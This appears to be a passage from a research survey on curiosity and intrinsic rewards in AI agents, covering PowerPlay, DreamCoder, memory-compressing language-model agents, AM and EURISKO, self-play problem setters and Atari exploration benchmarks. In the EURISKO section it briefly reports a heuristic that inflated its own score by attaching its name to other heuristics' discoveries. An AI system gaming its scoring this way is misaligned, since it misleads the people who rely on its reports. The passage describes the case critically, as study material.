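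Csaky's paper is a working draft that sets out hypotheses and reports no experiments. One planned test uses a grid world that the agent can see only in patches. At each step the agent chooses whether to observe, act or deliberate, and every token (a small unit of text or image data) that it reads or produces counts against its budget. Csaky predicts that an agent that divides its own budget will beat one that follows a fixed schedule with the same total budget. If a well-tuned schedule does just as well, the effort of deciding has probably cancelled the benefit. He also expects such agents to put resources into better sensors and other capabilities when these speed up learning enough to make up for the resources used.

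He concedes that counts of tokens or arithmetic operations are poor measures of physical energy use, because the same operation can use different amounts of energy on different hardware. An agent that minimises the count may therefore save less energy than it appears to.

### Counting a saving as an achievement

Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, avoids setting a price on each resource. PowerPlay keeps a problem solver, which can be a program or a neural network, together with a list of the tasks that it can already solve. It then searches for a new task and a change to the solver at the same time, and accepts the pair if it can show that:

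1. The old solver fails the new task.
2. The changed solver succeeds at it.
3. The changed solver still succeeds at every task on the list.

In PowerPlay, a task can include limits on the solver's size and running time. Doing an old job with less time or storage therefore counts as a new task if the old solver couldn't do it within those limits. Designers can require a minimum saving so that PowerPlay doesn't fill its task list with tiny improvements.

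For example, suppose a robot's solver takes up 1,000 bits and opens each of three doors in 60 steps. PowerPlay rejects a version that opens a fourth door but can no longer open the first. It accepts a 700-bit version that opens the same three doors just as quickly, because the old solver needs 1,000 bits to do so. It rejects a 700-bit version that takes 80 steps to open a door with a 60-step limit.

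Taken literally, the size limit causes a problem later. Once "open these doors with fewer than 1,000 bits" is on the list, every later solver must also stay under 1,000 bits, however many new doors the robot encounters.

A softer version of PowerPlay brings prices back. It gives a solver s the cost:

cost = L(s) + α × sum over tasks of [solving time − reward for the task]

L(s) is the solver's length in bits, and α (alpha) is the number of bits each step counts as. PowerPlay accepts a change if it lowers the total by more than a set amount. In the door example, the rewards are the same before and after, so we can ignore them. At α = 1, the old solver's total is 1,000 + 180 = 1,180, and the total for the 700-bit solver with one slow door is 700 + 200 = 900, so the change is worth making. At α = 20, the totals are 4,600 and 4,700, so it isn't. This version of PowerPlay can also forget a skill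 if the total still falls by enough.

Schmidhuber mentions another tradeoff between program length and running time, from the theory of optimal search, in which each extra bit of program must halve the running time to be justified. Ten extra bits would then have to make the solver about 1,000 times faster.

#### Checking that nothing is lost

PowerPlay's third condition takes the most computation to check. The simplest test reruns every task on the list. If each accepted change needed only one such test, building a list of 1,000 tasks would take about 500,000 runs, and failed candidates would add many more.

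To reduce this work, PowerPlay can record which parts of the solver each task uses. After a change, it only has to recheck the tasks that use the changed parts. If a change affects a part that 5 of the 1,000 tasks use, the other 995 need no new test. PowerPlay can also freeze all the old parts and only add new ones, which protects the old skills but prevents it from simplifying them.

PowerPlay accepts the first pair that passes, and its search favours pairs that are short to describe and quick to check. In one version, each extra bit in a candidate's length halves its share of the search time, and the total time keeps doubling until a candidate passes. Whether the next advance is a new skill or an old one that uses less memory or computation therefore depends on which the search finds first. The search also favours changes that affect few earlier tasks, which tends to divide the solver into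 separate parts. Schmidhuber reports that neural networks in the first experiments organised themselves this way. They often reused code from earlier skills, and sometimes sped up or compressed old skills instead of adding new ones.

Schmidhuber argues that PowerPlay could not go on forever inventing trivial tasks and giving each a separate part of the solver, because it would eventually run out of storage and have to use the same code for several tasks. On many machines this reuse should start sooner, because it is often the fastest way to solve a new task.

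Rechecking is harder in the real world, where the agent can't restore a door to its earlier state. The strict version therefore replays the recorded observations and checks that the new solver produces the same actions. This guards against forgetting, but it also rejects a solver that would have opened the door in a better way, since the recording can't show what other actions would have done to the door.

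Schmidhuber acknowledges that PowerPlay is also greedy. A long run of easy tasks can delay a hard one that would have been more useful. The skills it invents are not guaranteed to help with tasks that people set later, and he accepts that they may even slow the search for a solution.

### Rewriting a library of programs

PowerPlay finds savings only when its search happens to turn them up, whereas *DreamCoder* (2020) dedicates time to finding them. DreamCoder solves tasks by writing programs, and alternates between waking and sleep phases. While awake, it looks for programs that solve the tasks. In one sleep phase, it searches those programs for shared pieces and turns those pieces into routines in a library. In the other, it generates "fantasy" programs from the library and trains a neural network on them to predict which routines are likely to solve a given task.

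When it rewrites the library, DreamCoder tries to minimise:

size of the library + total size of the programs written with it

Suppose a robot has four programs of 10 instructions each, and all four contain the same six instructions for gripping and turning a handle. Together they take up 40 instructions. A library routine containing those six takes up 7, counting one for its name. Each program then needs its other four instructions plus one call to the routine, which makes 5. The total is 7 + 4 × 5 = 27, a saving of 13. If only one program had used the six instructions, the total would have risen from 10 to 12, so the routine wouldn't have been worth adding.

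The saving matters even if storage is plentiful, because shorter programs are easier to find. With 20 kinds of instruction, there are about 10 trillion possible programs of length 10. Once the robot has the routine as a 21st instruction, a program for a new door with the same kind of handle needs only 5 instructions, and there are about 4 million programs of that length. But the routine slows other searches. For a 10-instruction program that doesn't involve a handle, the extra choice at each position increases the number of possibilities by about 63%. A library of rarely used routines could therefore add more search time than it saves, which is one reason to train a network to predict which routines a task needs.

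DreamCoder learned libraries in eight domains. Its rewriting shortens programs without changing what they do, so it saves space without losing knowledge. But a smaller library gives an agent no reason to look for new tasks. A designer could add that incentive by rewarding the agent for the reduction in total size, which is 13 instructions in the example. This reward would be a form of compression progress applied to skills instead of observations.

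Finding the best routines takes a lot of computation, because any fragment that several programs share is a candidate. Stitch, a successor from *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (2022), finds them faster. It starts with a rough outline of a routine and fills in the details step by step. If an outline matches too little of the existing code, Stitch can discard every routine with that outline at once.

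### Language models that rewrite their notes

An agent built on a language model usually keeps a transcript of all its inputs, reasoning and actions, and processes the whole transcript again at every turn. Each turn needs more memory and computation as the transcript grows. Several groups have therefore trained such agents to keep short notes instead.

In *MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025), the agent writes a new summary at each turn that combines its earlier notes with what it has just found. The program then deletes the older material. The agent earns a reward for completing the task, such as answering a set of questions correctly, but nothing extra for a short summary. It learns to keep useful facts because it can no longer look back at the originals.

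Zhou and colleagues trained the agent on tasks that combined two questions and tested it on tasks with up to sixteen. On the longest, it performed 3.5 times as well as a general-purpose model about twice its size and used 3.7 times less memory. The savings were smaller against the best competing systems that kept their full transcripts, with peak memory 1.27 times lower and answers 1.78 times faster. The larger figures depend a good deal on which system the agent is compared with.

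*MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to very long documents. Its agent reads about 5,000 tokens at a time and overwrites a 1,024-token memory after each piece. At the end, it answers a question from the memory alone. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and the training algorithm gives every earlier memory update the same credit for the result.

| Document length in tokens | MemAgent | Ordinary long-context model |
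|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 81.3 | 61.7 |
| 112,000 | 79.7 | 51.6 |
| 896,000 | 74.2 | 0.0 |
| 3.5 million | 71.9 | not tested |

*Percentage of questions answered correctly, for models of similar size.*

MemAgent's score fell by about 9 percentage points between the shortest and longest documents, while the ordinary model failed completely at lengths well short of the longest. Training probably explains part of MemAgent's lead at 7,000 tokens, because Yu and colleagues made the test questions the same way as some of the training questions.

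A standard language model compares each token with the others in its window, so the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the window's length. Reading a long text in pieces therefore saves computation. Reading 3.5 million tokens in 700 pieces, with a window of about 8,000 tokens for each, takes around 270 times fewer comparisons than reading them all at once.

But the agent knows the question while it reads, so it can discard nearly everything that doesn't help answer it. The final memory is about 3,400 times shorter than the longest document, and answering a different question would probably require rereading the document from the start. A curious agent has a harder problem because it doesn't know what it will want to know later.

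*Memory-R1* (2025) comes closer to a lasting knowledge base. One part of the system manages an external store of memories, and another uses them to answer questions, earning a reward when its answer exactly matches the correct one. Trained on only 152 examples, the system achieved the best results to date on LoCoMo, a test about long conversations, and also worked on two other memory tests without retraining. The answering part improved more when paired with a stronger memory manager, which suggests that better memories help by themselves. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) continues the work on learned memory management.

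MEM1 and MemAgent save memory because the program limits how much they can use, which gives a different incentive from a penalty on use. MemAgent can use up to 1,024 tokens of memory without penalty, but no more. It therefore gains nothing by using only 200 tokens when 200 are enough, and it can't give up reward to get more tokens when a document needs them.

#### Paying for shorter reasoning

Designers can also penalize a language model for the text it writes while working out an answer. In Csaky's objective, such reasoning counts as computation. He warns that an agent's private notes can turn into a wordy code of its own unless something, such as a length penalty, limits them.

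The agent may save effort by getting more answers wrong. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and each token of reasoning subtracts 0.0001 points. An attempt of 500 tokens that succeeds 60% of the time scores 0.55 on average, while an attempt of 5,000 tokens that succeeds 95% of the time scores 0.45. The agent therefore learns to give the short attempt and loses 35 percentage points of accuracy. If the penalty per token is halved, the averages become 0.575 and 0.70, and the long attempt scores higher. On an easy problem that both attempts always solve, the short one scores higher whatever the size of the penalty. A modest penalty can therefore remove wasted effort from easy problems while leaving enough for hard ones, but the designer has to know roughly what a correct answer is worth.

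### Curiosity and the cost of wiring

Brains also use resources to compute, partly to build and run long connections between distant cells. In a 2026 study, Francesco Poli of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues combined a penalty for this kind of resource use with curiosity. Their abstract, in MindBlog's *Curiosity shapes brain-like architectures and functions* (2026), describes an experiment with 275 infants aged 8 to 15 months, followed by simulations with artificial neural networks.

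The infants watched coloured shapes appear on a screen in positions that followed learnable patterns. According to the news site Infobae, they looked away when their rate of learning fell below their own average. The agent at the pattern screen does much the same when its progress falls below the charge. The infants' threshold, however, comes from their recent experience, so no designer has to choose it.

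The researchers then trained thousands of networks on 20 tasks. The curious networks switched to another task when their learning slowed below a threshold, and the less curious ones switched at random. The researchers also placed the networks in a simulated three-dimensional space and penalised long connections. This penalty shaped the wiring, while curiosity affected only the switching between tasks, so no network received a curiosity reward for saving resources.

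The penalty alone did not produce a particularly complex structure. When the researchers added curiosity, the networks formed modules, densely connected groups with links between them. The density of connections first rose and then fell, much as it does in a developing human brain. All the networks mastered the training tasks, but those with curiosity did better on tasks outside their training.

The researchers compared this rise and fall with typical human development and estimated a simulated age of about 20 years for networks that combined curiosity with efficient wiring, and about 9 for networks without that combination. These ages describe how the wiring developed, not how intelligent the networks were.

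Alireza Modirshanechi, a researcher at the University of Göttingen who commented on the study, asked whether the other networks would develop the same structure if they trained for much longer. In IT之家's *研究发现：好奇心或驱动人类大脑形成复杂结构*, a Chinese news report, Poli replies that these networks had learned the training tasks just as well, so they were not simply slow learners, and that he expects them to stay much as they were. His argument is reasonable but not decisive, because a network's wiring can keep changing after its training scores level off.

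To answer Modirshanechi's question, researchers would have to train the less curious networks for longer. As MindBlog points out, even a close match between networks and brains on a few chosen features wouldn't show that infant brains develop by the same process.

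## How can a system decide which questions are worth asking?

An agent rewarded for learning progress ignores static, but it can still spend all its time on trivia. Suppose the pattern screen starts a new random sequence of 64 bits whenever the agent has learned the old one. Learning each sequence lowers the surprisal from 1 bit to 0, which earns a reward even though it doesn't help the agent learn the next sequence. There are more than 10^19 possible sequences, so the reward practically never runs out.

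Mathematics has the same problem, since a program can always prove something new by adding two large numbers it has never added before. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, describes an early baseline called the British Museum algorithm, which lists everything that follows from a set of axioms. The list would eventually include every theorem, but mathematicians would consider almost nothing on it mathematics. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, therefore separate answering given questions from coming up with good ones.

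### AM and its agenda

Douglas Lenat's program AM, from 1976, was an early attempt to automate the choice of questions. It started with about a hundred concepts from set theory, such as sets, lists and equality, but no numbers. Lenat guided it with 243 heuristics, rules of thumb that he wrote by hand. AM used some to propose things to try, some to carry them out, and others to score the results for usefulness and "interestingness".

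AM kept an agenda, a list of small jobs such as finding examples of equality. Each job came with reasons for doing it, and AM calculated a priority from the strength of those reasons and the scores of the concepts involved. At every step, it took the top job, gave it time and memory in proportion to its priority, and added any new jobs the heuristics proposed. If a heuristic proposed an existing job for a new reason, the job moved up the list.

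AM arrived at numbers by loosening its test for equality. It tested random pairs of objects and found that they were hardly ever equal, and one of its heuristics was to loosen any test that almost nothing passes. Under its original definition, two lists were equal if their first items were equal and the rest of the lists were equal too. AM dropped the check on the first items, so the new test only checked whether both lists ran out at the same time. Lists that pass this test have the same length, which gave AM the concept of number.

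From there, AM reached addition, multiplication and divisors. Another heuristic, looking at extreme cases, led it to the numbers with unusually few divisors, which are the primes. AM then conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture). It could not prove either, so it relied on examples.

### Why AM ran dry

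AM's later ideas were mostly dull. Lenat and Brown argue in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that this was because AM could not find new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. Its general rules about sets and functions took it as far as primes, but it needed rules about primes to go much further. Its successor, EURISKO, therefore treated heuristics as concepts that the program could alter and score. Lenat extended the approach to several other subjects in *EURISKO*, but one new heuristic raised its own score by adding its name to other heuristics' discoveries.

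Lenat and Brown found heuristics much harder to alter than mathematical concepts, which led them to attribute much of AM's apparent taste to its programming language, LISP. AM stored each concept as a short LISP program and invented concepts by changing these programs. Because LISP is built around lists, functions and recursion, a small change to a program for one mathematical idea often produced a program for another, as happened with equality. Small changes to a heuristic nearly always produced a useless one.

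Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, questioned whether anyone could tell from the published account how Lenat's program AM worked. They called its techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". Lenat agreed with their call for clearer reporting and admitted some sloppiness, but disputed most of their specific objections. Dietterich, a computer scientist, called AM a methodological failure because nobody did the follow-up studies needed to explain its successes and failures. Haase (1987) observed in *Discovery Systems* that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had appeared.

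### Practising where competence is rising

An agent can set itself goals and practise the ones at which it is improving, instead of scoring ideas by hand-written rules. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and his colleagues developed this approach, called goal exploration, for robots. A goal is an outcome, such as a ball ending up at a certain spot. The robot picks a goal, slightly changes the past action that came closest to achieving it, tries the new action, and records where the ball ends up. A failed attempt is still useful because it shows the robot how to get the ball to some other spot.

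The robot more often chooses the kinds of goal where its competence is changing fastest. This is learning progress again, but it measures what the robot can do rather than what it can predict. These can differ, because a robot that always misses may still predict its misses perfectly. In one experiment, a robot could push joysticks to make a second robot push a ball, so practice with the joysticks made practice with the ball possible.

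Testing an agent's competence at 25,000 goals, with 20 attempts at each, takes 500,000 attempts per round. MAGELLAN, a 2025 system for agents built on language models, instead trains a predictor to estimate the agent's chance of success from the wording of the goal. It measures learning progress by comparing the latest estimate with an older one. Success at growing one plant raises the estimate for growing similar plants, even if the agent has never tried them. In a simulated world of plants and animals, MAGELLAN was the only method in the comparison that let the agent fully master a large and changing set of goals. But people had written those goals, and the reward would have worked just as well with pointless ones.

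### Problems of middling difficulty

A system can also invent its own problems, as PowerPlay does. Two systems from 2025, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, train a language model to set problems that another copy of the model, or the same model in another role, can solve some of the time.

Absolute Zero sets problems about short computer programs. Each involves a program, an input and the resulting output, and the solver has to work out whichever of the three is missing. Running the code shows whether the answer is right. If the solver succeeds on a share p of its attempts, the problem-setter's reward is:

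r = 1 − p if p > 0, and r = 0 if p = 0

A problem that the solver gets right once in eight attempts earns a reward of 0.875, and one it gets right half the time earns 0.5. A problem it always or never gets right earns nothing, because the solver learns by comparing its good attempts with its bad ones, which it can't do if they all have the same result.

R-Zero sets mathematical questions and has no independent way to check the answers. It treats the solver's most common answer as correct. If p̂ is the share of attempts that agree with that answer, the reward, before a deduction for repetitive questions, is:

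r = 1 − 2 × |p̂ − 1/2|

R-Zero rewards a question most when half of the attempts to answer it agree. Both R-Zero and Absolute Zero improved their models without any human-written problems. Absolute Zero outscored models trained on tens of thousands of such problems in a combined test of coding and mathematics, and R-Zero raised a small model's average score on mathematics tests by about 6.5 points.

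R-Zero's most common answers became less reliable as the questions got harder. About 79% were correct in the first round of training and about 63% in the third, so the solver was increasingly learning from wrong answers.

R-Zero's reward also has a version of the noisy TV problem. Suppose the solver is asked whether a hidden coin shows heads and guesses at random ten times. On average, about 62% of its guesses will match the most common one, so the question earns a reward of about 0.75 even though the solver can learn nothing from it. Absolute Zero avoids this by accepting only programs that give the same output every time. But neither reward measures whether a problem matters. For example, multiplying long numbers without a calculator can be exactly hard enough to be rewarded, and a system could generate such problems endlessly.

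### Asking a model what people find interesting

OMNI (Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune, 2023) chooses tasks using both learning progress and a language model's judgement of what is interesting. It tells the model which tasks the agent already does well, and the model labels the others interesting or boring. The agent then practises a task more often if the task is labelled interesting and the agent is making progress on it. This assumes that a model trained on human writing has picked up much of what people care about.

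In Crafter, a simple survival game, the researchers added two kinds of tasks to the list of useful ones: dull variations, such as collecting a particular number of the same item, and tasks that were far too hard. Learning progress filters out the tasks that are too hard, because the agent doesn't improve at them, but it keeps the dull variations, which the agent can learn. OMNI's agent learned more of the useful tasks than agents that chose tasks by learning progress alone or at random.

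SENSEI, from 2025, does something similar with pictures. A model that handles both images and text compares pairs of pictures from an earlier exploration and chooses the more interesting one in each. SENSEI turns these choices into a reward, which its world model learns to predict. The agent first heads for situations with a high predicted reward, then looks for uncertainty from there. In a simulated robot workspace, it handled objects more often than Plan2Explore, which seeks only disagreement between models. But Amayuelas and colleagues point out that SENSEI's criterion for what is interesting is fixed before exploration begins. Like AM's heuristics, it may stop being useful once the agent reaches something new.

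### Experiments that change a belief

Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) argue in *AutoDiscovery* that models can't reliably imitate human judgements of what is interesting, since even scientists often disagree when they review each other's work. Their system looks for experiments whose results change a language model's estimate of whether a hypothesis is true. It starts with a dataset and no research question. Language models propose a hypothesis, write code to test it on the data, run the code and review the result.

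To measure the change, the system asks the language model GPT-4o 30 times whether the hypothesis is true, then another 30 times after showing it the result. If k₁ of the first answers and k₂ of the second are "true", the average beliefs are:

before = (1 + k₁) / 32, after = (1 + k₁ + k₂) / 62

Suppose 24 of the first 30 answers are "true", so the belief starts at 0.78. If only 3 of the 30 answers after the experiment are "true", the belief falls to 0.45. This crosses 0.5, so the search earns a reward of 1. If 9 are "true", the belief falls only to 0.55 and the search earns no reward.

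The second formula includes the first set of answers because language models tend to lose their earlier beliefs when they answer again after reading evidence. In one test, GPT-4o gave an average belief of 0.96 that health strongly predicts lifespan. After it read 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its answers averaged 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected with no prior belief. The formula gave 0.74.

The search builds a tree in which each new hypothesis follows from the experiments above it. The program picks a branch much as the player picks a slot machine in the earlier example, with surprises as the reward. Agarwal and colleagues ran 500 hypotheses on each of 21 datasets from fields such as biology, economics and behavioural science. They compared the search with four others: independent guesses, a single chain of experiments, a greedy search that always followed the best branch, and a beam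 search that kept the best eight candidates at each level. AutoDiscovery found 5–29% more surprises than the other four and did best on 17 of the 21 datasets. With a newer reasoning model, o4-mini, the greedy search did just as well.

People then rated hypotheses from searches that used four different rewards. Three of these rewards came from asking the model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful.

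| Reward for the search | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in belief | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model's rating of surprise | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model's rating of interest | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model's rating of usefulness | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

*Average human ratings, from 0 to 1.*

The first column is a strong result, although the overall figure of 0.67 is oddly higher than each of the figures for raters with low, medium and high familiarity with the data (0.64, 0.66 and 0.62). The paper calls the raters domain experts, but they didn't need to know the field in question. They had technical master's degrees or doctorates, were recruited through the survey site Prolific, and typically spent about a minute on each hypothesis.

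The other two columns hardly vary. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that "interesting" and "useful" are too vague to guide a search. But we would also expect these figures if people can judge interest well enough and surprising findings are no more interesting than the rest.

Rewarding changes of belief may also favour mistakes. If 500 false hypotheses each have a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, about 25 will pass, and these are the results most likely to overturn a sound belief. Agarwal and colleagues add that people need to check the findings because the models sometimes invent variables that aren't in the data. In February 2026, the team replaced the all-or-nothing reward with the size of the change in average belief, because many informative results fell just short of the threshold. This makes the search smoother but doesn't reduce the reward for a lucky result.

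### Learning a taste for mathematics

AM's successors in mathematics also began with hand-written measures of interestingness. HR, a program from 2000, scored new concepts for qualities such as novelty and comprehensibility (how few steps it took to build them). In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) had a program search for the measure instead. In their environment, FERMAT, an agent builds definitions and conjectures from earlier ones and sends the conjectures to an automated prover. The measure guides which concepts the agent develops next.

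A language model writes candidate measures as short Python programs. Each measure guides the agent through a series of one-minute runs and is scored by how many ideas from a fixed list the agent reaches. For number theory, the list has 180 concepts and statements from an introductory textbook. The language model then writes new measures based on the best ones. The researchers compared an existing method of this kind, FunSearch, with their own EvoAbstract, which also saves useful pieces of code from successful measures for reuse.

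| Measure | From zero, successor and equality | From basic arithmetic | In a finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Novelty | 4.5 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Comprehensibility | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| FunSearch | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

*Average number of listed ideas reached per run, from three starting points.*

The learned measures clearly beat the hand-written ones, while novelty was no better than chance from two of the three starting points. Given zero, the successor function (which adds 1) and equality, the agent reached addition, multiplication and divisibility. But the learned measures could still overrate equality, which is useful early on but later leads to many redundant statements. The list also limits which concepts the measures can learn to score highly, because a concept that no textbook contains scores zero even if it is better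 than those in the textbooks.

Other recent systems also reward middling difficulty, by favoring conjectures that their prover can only just prove. Gangloff objects that this difficulty depends as much on the prover as on the conjecture. A long proof of a short statement is another common sign that a result is interesting, but a routine calculation can also give a short statement with a long proof, and Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes only a few lines.

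Gangloff tested such signs against mathematicians' own choices in Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics whose contributors had marked 3,205 theorems as main results. The test was to rank a marked theorem above an unmarked one from the same field, where guessing succeeds 50% of the time. Ranking by the depth of the chain of results behind a theorem alone was correct 73% of the time. Accuracy was 78% with a weighted combination of features of the statement and proof, 76% with a language model given only the statement, and 81% with both. Including how often later theorems used the result did not improve accuracy.

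For definitions, the features available at the start scored only 61%, compared with 68% for later use and 55% for the language model. This is a problem for programs like AM and FERMAT, which have to decide whether a new definition is worth pursuing before anything uses it. Gangloff suggests keeping new definitions provisionally and judging them by what they lead to. The features were also poor at distinguishing a theorem from close variants. Without clues from the surrounding text, they identified the real theorem 33% of the time, compared with 21% by chance.

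### Where human judgement comes in

All of these systems depend on human judgement somewhere, even those that do without human-written problems.

| System | What people supply |
|---|---|
| AM | Heuristics, starting concepts and a well-suited language |
| Goal exploration and MAGELLAN | The range of possible goals |
| Absolute Zero and R-Zero | The kinds of problem and a pretrained model |
| OMNI and SENSEI | The material from which the judging model learned people's interests |
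| AutoDiscovery | Datasets, and the writing from which the model got its beliefs |
| FERMAT | A list of textbook ideas |

Amayuelas and colleagues think AutoDiscovery comes closer than SENSEI or WorldLLM to choosing its own questions, but they note that people still choose its datasets. A fixed list, as in FERMAT, is easy to check but rewards only rediscovery. A language model's judgement covers far more questions, but it comes from what people have already written about.

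In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave a small language model, Qwen3-4B, tools for reading and writing files, told it to be curious, and let it choose its own tasks. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker and several programs for spotting perfect numbers and squares, all common programming exercises in its training data. When it didn't record a finished task, it often set itself the same one again. The researchers could steer it towards newer tasks with occasional feedback, but it didn't save the feedback, so the effect soon wore off.

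The agent was very good at solving the tasks it set itself, so its trouble was in choosing them. A larger model might choose better, and this system did not measure or reward learning.

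## Do curiosity rewards help on tasks that people care about?

The best-known successes of curiosity rewards came from Montezuma's Revenge, but each new reward was tested with a different learning algorithm and a different amount of training. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, removed these differences by adding several rewards to the same algorithm, Rainbow, and training it on 60 Atari games for 200 million frames each.

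Their baseline was ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action it rates highest and occasionally takes a random one. After the first million frames, 1% of its actions were random. They also tested NoisyNets, which explores by adding noise to the network's weights and uses no bonus. The table covers the seven games that researchers had classed as hardest to explore.

| Game | ε-greedy | Pseudo-counts | RND | ICM | NoisyNets |
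|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,028 | 5,199 | 2,796 | 2,435 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 5,277 | 19,422 | 26,364 | 4,340 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,246 | 1,333 | 1,338 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,623 | 1,684 | 1,470 | 3,025 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,555 | 1,556 | 1,646 |
| Freeway | 34 | 34 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| Pitfall! | −5 | −7 | −2 | −36 | −16 |

*Average score over five runs.*

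In Montezuma's Revenge, the two best bonuses multiplied the score by more than six, although RND scored barely higher than the older pseudo-counts. In the other six games, no bonus clearly beat ε-greedy, and in Gravitar all of them did worse. The Private Eye scores are too erratic to rank the methods. For example, a second version of pseudo-counts averaged 26,765 after 100 million frames and 12,211 after 200 million.

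The results look much the same across the full set of games. RND scored higher than ε-greedy in 25 of the 60 games, lower in 34 and the same in one. The margins were often small, but some losses were large, such as 2,675 points against 12,578 in Chopper Command, where rewards are easy to find. Pseudo-counts raised the score in Seaquest from about 16,000 to 27,000, but scored zero in Elevator Action, where ε-greedy scored about 76,000. NoisyNets gave the most consistent improvement.

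Ali Taïga and colleagues tested two possible explanations for the bonuses' poor results. The first was that researchers usually tune bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, so the team retuned two bonuses on five easier games. This helped on those five but not on other easy games. The second was that the agents had trained too little. But even with a billion frames of training, no method improved much on the hard games, except RND on Montezuma's Revenge.

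Curiosity did better in an older comparison, where Bellemare and colleagues used the weaker A3C learner and found that their count bonus beat no bonus across 60 games. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow already provides some of the benefit of a bonus, because it stores past experience and replays the most instructive moments more often. An agent that stumbles on a rare reward can then learn from it many times without having to reach it again. Their test isolates the bonus, though, so it leaves out other parts of the original systems that may also matter, such as RND's separate estimates of future novelty and future score.

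### Going back before exploring

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, attribute the limits of earlier methods to two failures. The first, detachment, is losing track of a promising place to explore from. Suppose an agent explores half of a left-hand corridor, and then the bonuses in a right-hand corridor draw it away. By the time it finishes on the right, its policy may no longer be able to guide it through the left-hand corridor. The bonuses along the first half have also faded, so nothing leads it back to the unexplored half.

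The second failure, derailment, happens when exploration keeps the agent from returning to a place it has already found. If a route needs 500 exact actions and 1% of actions are random, the agent has less than a 1% chance of completing it without a random action.

Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of places and repeats four steps:

1. Choose a place from the archive, favouring promising ones.
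2. Return there without exploring on the way.
3. Explore from there, in the basic version by taking 100 mostly random actions.
4. Add any new places to the archive, and replace the stored route to a known place if the new one is shorter or scores higher.

A "place" is a group of similar screens, which the program forms by shrinking each picture until small differences disappear. The basic version returns to a place by restoring a saved state of the game. The resulting list of actions works only if the game behaves identically every time. A second phase therefore trains a policy on the best routes, using the backward method that Salimans and Chen had applied to a human playthrough, and adds random disturbances so that the policy learns to cope with them.

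| Game | Previous best | Average human | Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 11,618 | 4,753 | 43,791 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 6,463 | 6,954 |
| Private Eye | 26,364 | 69,571 | 95,756 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,351 | 7,588 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 12,326 | 19,671 |

*Mean scores with sticky actions, which is why Never Give Up's 8,400 points in Pitfall! do not count.*

Ecoffet and colleagues defined places by the player's room and position, and in Montezuma's Revenge also by the level and keys. With these definitions, scores rose to 102,571 in Pitfall! and 1,731,645 in Montezuma's Revenge, above the human record of 1.2 million for Montezuma's Revenge.

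Restoring saved states is a large advantage that most rival agents didn't have. *Go-Explore* (2019), the first paper on the method, also acknowledges that many rivals had to handle random disturbances throughout training, while its own agent trained partly without them. A later version addresses both objections by learning a policy that travels back to a chosen place instead of restoring a saved state. With the hand-made definition of places, it still scored 97,728 in Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 in Pitfall!, so restoring saved states isn't the only reason that Go-Explore works.

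Ecoffet and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. The only reward came when the object reached the right shelf. An agent with a count-based bonus used the same definition of places as Go-Explore but never earned this reward in a billion frames, 50 times as much experience as Go-Explore's exploration phase used. It got bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably. Policies trained with both phases of Go-Explore succeeded in 99% of trials.

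Go-Explore still relies on novelty, since it stores whatever is new, but it uses novelty to organise the search instead of adding it to the reward. The robot test suggests that this difference can matter more than the exact formula for a bonus.

### Learning how much curiosity to use

*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) kept the bonus from Never Give Up and let the agent adjust the bonus's weight. Never Give Up gathers the same amount of experience with each of its 32 policies, even those that don't help in the current game. Agent57 instead treats the policies, which differ in both β and the discount factor γ, as 32 slot machines. It picks one before each episode, using the task scores from recent episodes. It ignores older scores because a policy that is useful early in training may be useless later.

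In Gravitar and Crazy Climber, Agent57 tended at first to choose policies with a high β, the weight on the curiosity reward, and then moved to policies that gave more weight to the score. In Hero, it generally chose a high β throughout, so no single setting would have suited all three games.

Agent57 was the first learning agent to beat the human benchmark in all 57 games of a standard Atari set. Never Give Up had beaten it in 51. A control agent that had no curiosity reward and adjusted only its discount factor beat it in 54, and the control agent's median score was higher, at about 24 times the human level against Agent57's 19. Curiosity therefore helped in the three games where the control agent failed, but somewhat lowered scores in games that both agents could already play well.

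Skiing was the last game in which Agent57 beat the human score, after 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play. Agent57 probably didn't need curiosity for this game. Skiing penalises missed gates only at the end of the run, and an agent without curiosity also beat the human score once it had a discount factor of 0.9999, which gives late penalties more weight. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a successor that cut the experience needed 200-fold, to about 390 million frames.

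These results also come from easier conditions than Go-Explore's. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that the Agent57 tests were mostly deterministic, without the sticky actions that researchers recommend.

### When the bonus outweighs the task

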